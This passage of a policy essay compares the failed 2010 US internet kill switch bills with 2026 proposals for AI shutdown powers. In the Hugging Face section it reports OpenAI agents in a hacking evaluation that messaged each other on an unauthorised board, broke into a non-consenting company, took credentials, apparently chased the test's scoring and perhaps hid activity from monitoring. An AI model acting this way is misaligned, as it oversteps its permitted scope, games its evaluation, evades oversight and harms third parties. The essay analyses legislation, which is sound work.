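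S. 3480 was in some ways better for companies than H.R. 9917, the AI bill. An order under H.R. 9917 has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't protect companies that obey from lawsuits, as S. 3480 would have done in some cases.

But S. 3480 left the emergency measures undefined, so it was unclear whether they included disconnecting a network. Lieberman added to the worry ten days later when he said on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and "We need to have that here too." The sponsors disliked the name "internet kill switch", but people kept using it. Two dozen civil-liberties groups wrote to the sponsors with concerns about free speech and privacy.

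A 2010 survey by Unisys, a technology company, found that 61% of Americans thought the President should be able to shut down portions of the internet during a coordinated attack. That support didn't produce a law, and neither has support from the 86% who want an off switch for AI.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved S. 3480 on 24 June, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senate leaders were still trying to combine it with another committee's cybersecurity bill, from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, when that Congress ended in January 2011. S. 3480 expired then, about three weeks before Egypt turned off its internet, so the Egyptian shutdown did not cause the bill's failure, though people often link the two.

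### The older power in section 706

The President already had a shutdown power of a kind. Section 706 of the Communications Act has two relevant parts:

- Wire communication: the President may close any facility, or let the government take it over, after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress added this in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.
- Radio communication: the President may close stations in a wider range of emergencies, including a public disaster. Mobile phones and Wi-Fi use radio, so this part may now matter more than its drafters expected.

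No president has used section 706 to turn off the internet, and no court has ruled on its scope. At a Senate hearing in June 2010, Philip Reitinger, a Homeland Security official, cited it as a power the government already had. The sponsors then argued that their bill was more limited than section 706 because the bill required the least disruptive measure and set a time limit.

They were right about that, but S. 3480 would not have repealed section 706, so a president could still have tried to use the old law to avoid the new limits. H.R. 9917 has the same weakness because it would leave export controls unchanged. In 2020, senators including Rand Paul proposed removing the internet from the President's powers under section 706, but that bill also failed.

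Officials have sometimes prepared for shutdowns without asking Congress. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels, fearing that someone could set off a bomb by phone. The resulting confusion led the federal government to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006, a procedure for deciding on such shutdowns that few people knew about.

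### Egypt turns off the internet

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the country's main internet providers withdrew the routes that networks abroad used to reach them. Renesys, a company that monitored internet traffic, estimated that about 93% of Egyptian networks became unreachable. The providers went offline one after another over several minutes, which suggested to Renesys that officials had telephoned each in turn. The government also had mobile phone service cut.

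The internet came back on 2 February. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day. The protests continued, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour later argued that the shutdown had spread the unrest, partly because people who couldn't follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening.

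A similar shutdown would have been much harder in the United States, which had thousands of providers, but Egypt had shown Americans what a government might do with the power. Egypt's shutdown helped opponents of such a power because officials had stopped something people needed, whereas most incidents in the history of emergency stops involve something dangerous that nobody could stop in time.

Lieberman, Collins and Carper condemned the Egyptian government and said they would never support a law that let anybody shut down the internet. On 17 February they introduced a new version, S. 413, with "Internet Freedom" in its title. The bill said no federal official would have the authority to shut down the internet, and it let companies challenge their inclusion on the list in court. It got no further than a committee hearing. In May the White House sent Congress its own cybersecurity plan, which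 contained no new shutdown power.

The sponsors then dropped the emergency power. The final version of their Cybersecurity Act of 2012 made security standards mostly voluntary, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, still opposed it as a step towards regulation. Supporters needed 60 Senate votes to end debate and got 52 in August and 51 in November. The bill failed even without a government kill switch, so distrust of one was only one obstacle.

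### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The evaluation prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to a company blog post quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

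METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day.

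The agents accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or the datasets its users see.

Lieu and Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The House print of the bill has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public and a week before OpenAI knew it was involved. The break-in gave the sponsors an audience, but it can't have prompted the drafting, despite serious concerns reported by Reason that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The drafters may have been reacting to the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June, which Lieu's office also cites.

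### Would H.R. 9917 have covered it?

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the break-in. Fox News concludes that the break-in would "probably not" have triggered the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast raises the same doubt because the incident began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI didn't yet offer to anyone. A lawyer would have to go through each of the bill's definitions to settle the disagreement.

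#### The company and its models

OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was many times the bill's $500 million threshold. However, GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it had no 2025 revenue, and the unreleased model had never had any. The bill would therefore cover OpenAI only if officials treated its GPT models as one technology.

The bill would normally exclude the unreleased model because nobody outside the company could use it. But the definition of a covered *technology* depends only on computing cost. A government lawyer could argue that OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, so an incident involving any of its expensive models counts. The lawyer could also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, was involved in the attack.

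#### The kind of incident

Two of the four kinds of covered incident clearly don't fit. Nobody had given a shutdown instruction for the agents to sabotage, and there were no deaths or known losses near $100 million.

Loss of control fits better, since it requires a model to pursue a goal that its developer didn't intend. OpenAI could reply that it had told the agents to hack, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which suggests that they had a goal of their own. The unauthorised message board might also count as concealment, if the agents used it to hide their activity from OpenAI's monitoring.

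#### The exclusion for testing

OpenAI could claim the bill's exclusion for structured testing, since the break-in began in a test. The government's best answer is that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, so breaking into its computers wasn't testing in the ordinary sense of the word.

The government would probably win this point, but it would also need to win on revenue, and OpenAI could contest both in court. Congress could remove most of the doubt by amending the law to end the exclusion for testing as soon as a model affects the systems of anyone who hasn't agreed to the test, and to apply the revenue test to the company's AI business as a whole.

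#### What an order would have achieved

Even a bill with those amendments would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI found out too late. The duty to report would have added little, because it would have allowed OpenAI 15 days and the company told the public within one day. An order could have required OpenAI to preserve the model's weights and records and to keep the agents off until officials were satisfied that the fault was fixed. Those powers would have been useful, but they are much less than most people expect of a kill switch.

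The FRONTIER Act deals more directly with a model still inside the company. According to Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Act's emergency orders could restrict a developer's "internal use" of a model as well as its release. But the Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the theft of some datasets and credentials might not have met that standard.

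### From July to September in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as H.R. 9917, so the House had two different emergency powers to choose from within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page draft that the pair released in June. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. The two therefore divided it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Obernolte, whose party controlled the House, called the process "frustratingly slow".

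In mid-September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that legislators in both parties still expected no legislation to advance. Republican senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress hadn't even finished a budget. Democratic senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and apparently didn't consider the Hugging Face incident to be one.

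The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committees and debate but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul objected. This blocked only the shortcut, and Kennedy could still seek a committee hearing and a normal vote, though he would need 60 senators to end debate if opponents filibustered. He made the request on the same day he had planned to introduce the bill, which shows how little preparation it had received.

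### Newsom's veto and Newsom's order

California's legislature went further than Congress, passing SB 1047 in August 2024 before any incident had occurred, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, close to the one in H.R. 9917, so his objection applies to the federal bill too.

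In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, he issued an executive order directing experts to consider a kill switch. The break-in may have helped change his mind, and so may the general alarm that month. But the legislature's session had ended on 31 August, so an executive order was almost the only tool he could use quickly, and it can't impose the kind of duty on private companies that a statute can.

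Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and any law based on the panel's work will need his successor's signature. A governor's veto is close to final in California, where the legislature last overrode one more than 40 years ago.

Congress could also overrule the state. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting and audits. Trahan now wants to override only weaker state laws, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. The dispute is more about who regulates AI than about shutdowns, but it could delay any bill that addresses both.

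### Trump's position

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

Trump's more serious reason, given in the same post, was that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the post at greater length. This is partly true, since his Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June without a new law. But while Lieberman cited an old power in 2010 to argue for a narrower one, Trump cites existing powers to argue that Congress need do nothing. That leaves officials with broad laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

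Trump's opposition may not be absolute. The day before, he had told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", though he complained about the people asking for them. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the technology chiefs. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted companies to take the lead, and said that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose the race to China. David Sacks told the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they had a selfish reason to, because they could face huge liability for a damaging cyberattack.

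### The November elections

Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This doesn't show that they voted for a kill switch, because the question combined AI with data centres. Crowell & Moring notes that voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills and noise.

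Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill, H.R. 9917, in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats. On 18 November House Democrats made him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking leadership post. But Republicans control both houses until January, so Lieu still needs their leaders to schedule a vote. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

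The new majorities would make a hearing much easier to get, but they are too small to pass a law without Republican votes. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, its supporters will need four Republican senators to end debate. Giella reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

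Committee leaders can also cause delays. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A similar division between committees helped delay the cybersecurity bills in 2010.

The incidents led a group of House members from both parties, including Moran, to form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When a system fails, the caucus will collect information from industry and intelligence contacts and report to Congress. The members needed nobody's permission to form it, and like the emergency team that followed the Morris worm, it was quick to set up because it has no power to give orders.

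### Why the incidents were not enough

The two disputes resemble each other in most of the ways that matter to a legislator.

| | Internet, 2010–2011 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | None in the United States; Egyptians who lost the internet | One company, with limited losses |
| Agreed remedy | No, two Senate committees had rival bills | No, at least half a dozen approaches |
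| Organised opposition | Civil-liberties groups, then business | The White House and critics of regulation |
| Who could block it | Senate leaders and committees | Committee leaders, 41 senators, or usually the President |
| Who would hold the switch | President and Homeland Security | Homeland Security, or the company in Kennedy's bill |

The Chatsworth collision had visible victims. It killed 25 people, and everyone could understand what had happened. Most Hugging Face users would not have noticed the incident there if the company had stayed silent. The outages of November 2026 affected far more people, but Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said investigators had concluded that they were not a cyberattack. No AI system is known to have caused the outages, so supporters of a kill switch can't easily use them to argue for one.

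*An agreed remedy.* After Chatsworth, Congress had a nearly finished rail safety bill to pass. The break-in at Hugging Face had several plausible remedies, depending on what a legislator thought had gone wrong:

- Nobody had the power to stop the agents: a kill switch.
- Nobody outside OpenAI was checking its tests: compulsory audits, as in the FRONTIER Act.
- The victim had no clear way to make OpenAI pay: Senators Hawley and Murphy would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents.
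- Companies should not build such systems yet: Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban superintelligence.

These measures are compatible, but they compete for the same hearings and votes. A legislator who dislikes one of them can also cite another as a respectable reason to wait.

The cases differ most in organised opposition. In 2012 the main business lobby helped defeat the cybersecurity bill, whereas in 2026 some of the companies that a law would regulate asked for one. According to Stanciuc, Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never before seen an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation. But Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were asking for outside evaluators and international coordination, which does not imply that they support a $20 million daily fine for ignoring an order.

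In 2010 critics did not trust a president with a shutdown switch, and Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 gave them a real example of what they feared. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic has had some of the same effect. Trump's claim that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail may reassure his supporters, but it is also the critics' best argument for limiting who can order a shutdown. Kennedy's bill avoids this problem by leaving the switch with the company, but one senator still blocked it for a different reason.

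### How much two cases can prove

The internet dispute shows that legislators can propose a shutdown power without a disaster to prompt it, and that a dramatic use of such a power elsewhere can damage the proposal. It doesn't really test whether a disaster leads to a mandate, because there was no disaster of the kind S. 3480 was meant to stop.

It is too soon to tell whether the remaining incident, at Hugging Face, will lead to a mandate, because only four and a half months have passed. Mandates for circuit breakers and pipeline valves each came about a year after the disasters that prompted them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if half of all incidents like this one eventually lead to a mandate, and a quarter of those mandates arrive within four and a half months, then the chance of a mandate falls from 50% to about 43% once that period passes without one. The lack of a mandate so far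 is fairly weak evidence that none will come.

Two cases also can't separate the effects of the five obstacles, since nearly all of them were present both times. Other cases help a little. The wireless industry fought the smartphone kill switch and lost, so organised opposition isn't always decisive. The phone's owner controlled that switch, which suggests that trust in whoever holds the switch matters a good deal. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 is evidence against this, because it failed even though its sponsors had removed the switch.

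The next Congress may provide a better comparison. If it requires kill switches but refuses to let officials order a shutdown, distrust of the government was probably the main obstacle. If it passes neither measure, even though several companies have asked for rules, the more likely cause is the lack of an agreed remedy or the number of people who can block a bill.
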